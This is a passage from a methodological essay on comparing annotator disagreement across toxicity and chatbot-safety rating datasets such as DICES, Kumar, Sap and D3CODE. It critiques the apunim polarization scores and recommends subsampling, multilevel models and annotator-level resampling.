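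Prabhakaran and colleagues' results partly support the interpretation based on the formula. In DICES-350, they found slightly more agreement among Black annotators than between Black annotators and others (a ratio of 1.06), which matches the group's negative apunim score. They found less agreement among Asian annotators than between Asian annotators and others (0.87), which matches that group's positive score. Seven of the ten groups by age, gender and race match in this way. The comparison is only rough, because Prabhakaran and colleagues used the overall safety rating while Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used only the ratings for bias.

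Neither of the ratios for Black and Asian annotators was significant when Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled annotators between groups, keeping each person's ratings together. Apunim's test makes a separate random split for each comment, so it does not account for one person's habits affecting their ratings of hundreds of comments. For DICES-350, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos list a "support" of 9,077 for Black annotators. This equals 29 people times 313 conversations, and the other racial groups' figures are also multiples of 313, so the support counts ratings. It also includes ratings from the people whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded for poor work. The DICES-990 score comes from a pool with only 11 Black annotators.

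Several things could explain the change of sign. The annotators are different people, DICES-990 compares Black annotators with random groups that mix Indians and Americans, and the Kumar comments come from social media instead of chatbots. With 11 and 29 people, the change could also be due to chance.

The largest score in any of the four datasets is 0.532, for transgender annotators in the Kumar data. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos call this the highest degree of polarization and take it as support for their method, but it rests on only 31 cases. If these are ratings, as in DICES-350, and each comment needs at least three from the group, they come from at most ten comments. Each batch of twenty comments had one panel of five people who rated all of them, so the 31 cases may even come from a single panel. The score therefore does not reliably show how transgender people in general judge toxicity.

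In three datasets, men have positive apunim scores and women have negative ones. The signs reverse in DICES-350, where neither score is significant. The score for women is ten times as large in the Sap data as in DICES-990, but the Sap posts have about six annotators each and the DICES-990 conversations have 73. The size of apunim changes with the number of annotators when two groups hold opposite views, so this difference does not show that women's views were ten times as distinctive in the Sap data.

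Three rows of the appendix table for DICES-990 (the oldest age group, multiracial annotators and "other" education) repeat the DICES-350 results, so the main text is the better source for anyone reusing the DICES-990 scores.

### Comparing like with like

To compare a large panel with a small one, a researcher can estimate what the large panel would have shown with fewer annotators. Aroyo and colleagues recommend DICES for this purpose because it has enough ratings per conversation to simulate a study of typical size. If ten of the 104 annotators in DICES-350 call a conversation unsafe and the other 94 call it safe, the full panel shows disagreement, but five annotators drawn at random from it would disagree only 40% of the time. Averaging such probabilities over all 350 conversations gives the percentage of conversations expected to show disagreement with five annotators each. This can be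 compared with the 85% from Kumar and colleagues, who also used five annotators per item.

Comparing group disagreement across datasets requires the same number of annotators per item from each group. Imitating the larger Sap study would mean drawing two Black and four White annotators from DICES for each conversation. The match would still be incomplete, because Sap and colleagues split the White annotators equally between conservatives and liberals, and DICES did not record politics. To imitate the Kumar data, one would keep the same five people for twenty conversations at a time. Drawing new people for each conversation would make the subsamples vary less from one to the next than real panels do.

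Researchers should draw the ratings without replacement. Two ratings drawn with replacement from a panel of five come from the same person one time in five, which lowers the measured disagreement by 20%. With a panel of 104, the reduction is only 1%, so drawing with replacement brings back the dependence on K that the subsampling is meant to remove.

The main drawback is that the dataset with the fewest annotators per item limits the comparison. The Kumar dataset has five annotators per comment, which cannot be raised to twenty, and many of its comments have no annotator from a small group. Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem for the groups in their dataset by setting equal quotas, but few datasets are designed this way.

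Subsampling is unnecessary for statistics whose expected value doesn't depend on K. These include the variance with K − 1 in the denominator, the share of annotator pairs who disagree, the average signed gap, and the corrected squared gap. For example, if 10% of people would call a comment toxic, two different annotators disagree about it 18% of the time on average, whether the panel has five people or 104. Researchers should average these statistics over items first, because counting the items above a threshold or taking a square root on each item before averaging makes the result depend on K again.

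Another approach is to fit one multilevel model to all the datasets, with separate terms for people, items and datasets, and group effects that can differ between datasets. The model gives more weight to groups with more people and more ratings, so the panels don't have to be the same size. Homan and colleagues combined the two DICES datasets in this way. But if two datasets share neither people nor items, no model can separate differences in how strict the annotators are from differences in how safe the items are. Researchers can still compare the gaps between groups, because the model estimates each gap within a single dataset.

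For any statistic, the confidence interval should come from resampling annotators together with all their ratings, as Pandita and colleagues did for DICES-350. For the Kumar data, the natural unit to resample is the whole batch. Resampling this way makes the intervals appropriately wide, but it does not remove bias, and it works poorly for a group of 11 people.

A comparison of two datasets should use the confidence interval for the difference between their group gaps. Suppose the gap is 0.10 in one dataset, with a standard error of 0.04, and 0.04 in another, with a standard error of 0.03. Only the first gap is significant, but the difference between them is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, so there is little evidence that the datasets differ. Lists of which groups were significant in which dataset, like those for apunim, can lead readers to conclude that datasets differ without testing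 the difference.

### Differences that equal numbers leave in place

Even with equal panels, the datasets would differ because their annotators answered different questions. DICES counts a conversation as unsafe if the annotator answers "yes" to any of a series of questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, with 16 questions in DICES-350 and 24 in DICES-990. If an annotator had an independent 2% chance of answering "yes" to each, the conversation would be counted as unsafe 28% of the time with 16 questions and 38% with 24. In D3CODE, half of the participants read a definition of "extremely offensive" and the other half used their own.

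Variance and nDFU are not comparable between a five-point scale and a three-way choice. Converting both to yes or no allows a comparison, but the result depends on the cutoff, and coding mistakes are easy to make. Orlikowski and colleagues put 70% of the ratings in their Kumar sample at "moderately toxic" or higher. Kumar and colleagues report that 53% of comments have a median of "not at all toxic", so at least three of the five ratings on each of those comments are "not at all toxic". At most 68% of all ratings can therefore be "moderately toxic" or higher. The sample was random, so someone probably swapped the two labels.

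The choice of items alone can have a large effect on measured disagreement. Davani and colleagues took the majority vote of each of eight regions on every comment and calculated the standard deviation of those votes. It averaged 0.47 for comments that mention social groups, 0.41 for those likely to divide people and 0.31 for those with moral sentiment. The annotators, the scale and the number of ratings were about the same for all three, so a dataset containing only comments that mention social groups would have shown much more disagreement between regions than one containing only comments with moral sentiment.

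However, the standard deviation of 0.47 is weak evidence of differences between regions, because with only about four people per region, majority votes often differ by chance. If all eight regions had identical views and were evenly divided on every comment, the standard deviation would still average about 0.46.

Choosing items because earlier annotators disagreed about them creates a further problem when each item had few ratings. Davani and colleagues chose half of their comments because the average toxicity score in Jigsaw's earlier data was near 0.5. Arhin and colleagues counted the annotators for Jigsaw comments that scored 0.5 or higher, and more than half of those comments had ten or fewer. Annotators will have split evenly on some comments by chance, and a new panel will tend to agree more about those comments. Disagreement could therefore fall from the old ratings to the new ones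 even if the new annotators were no more inclined to agree.

The overlap between D3CODE and Jigsaw is still useful because two separate pools of people rated the same comments, so differences between their ratings of those comments cannot come from the choice of items. The differences could come from the question, since Jigsaw asked about toxicity and D3CODE asked about offensiveness. To separate the effect of the annotators from the effect of the question, researchers would need to give some annotators both questions or ask both pools the same question.
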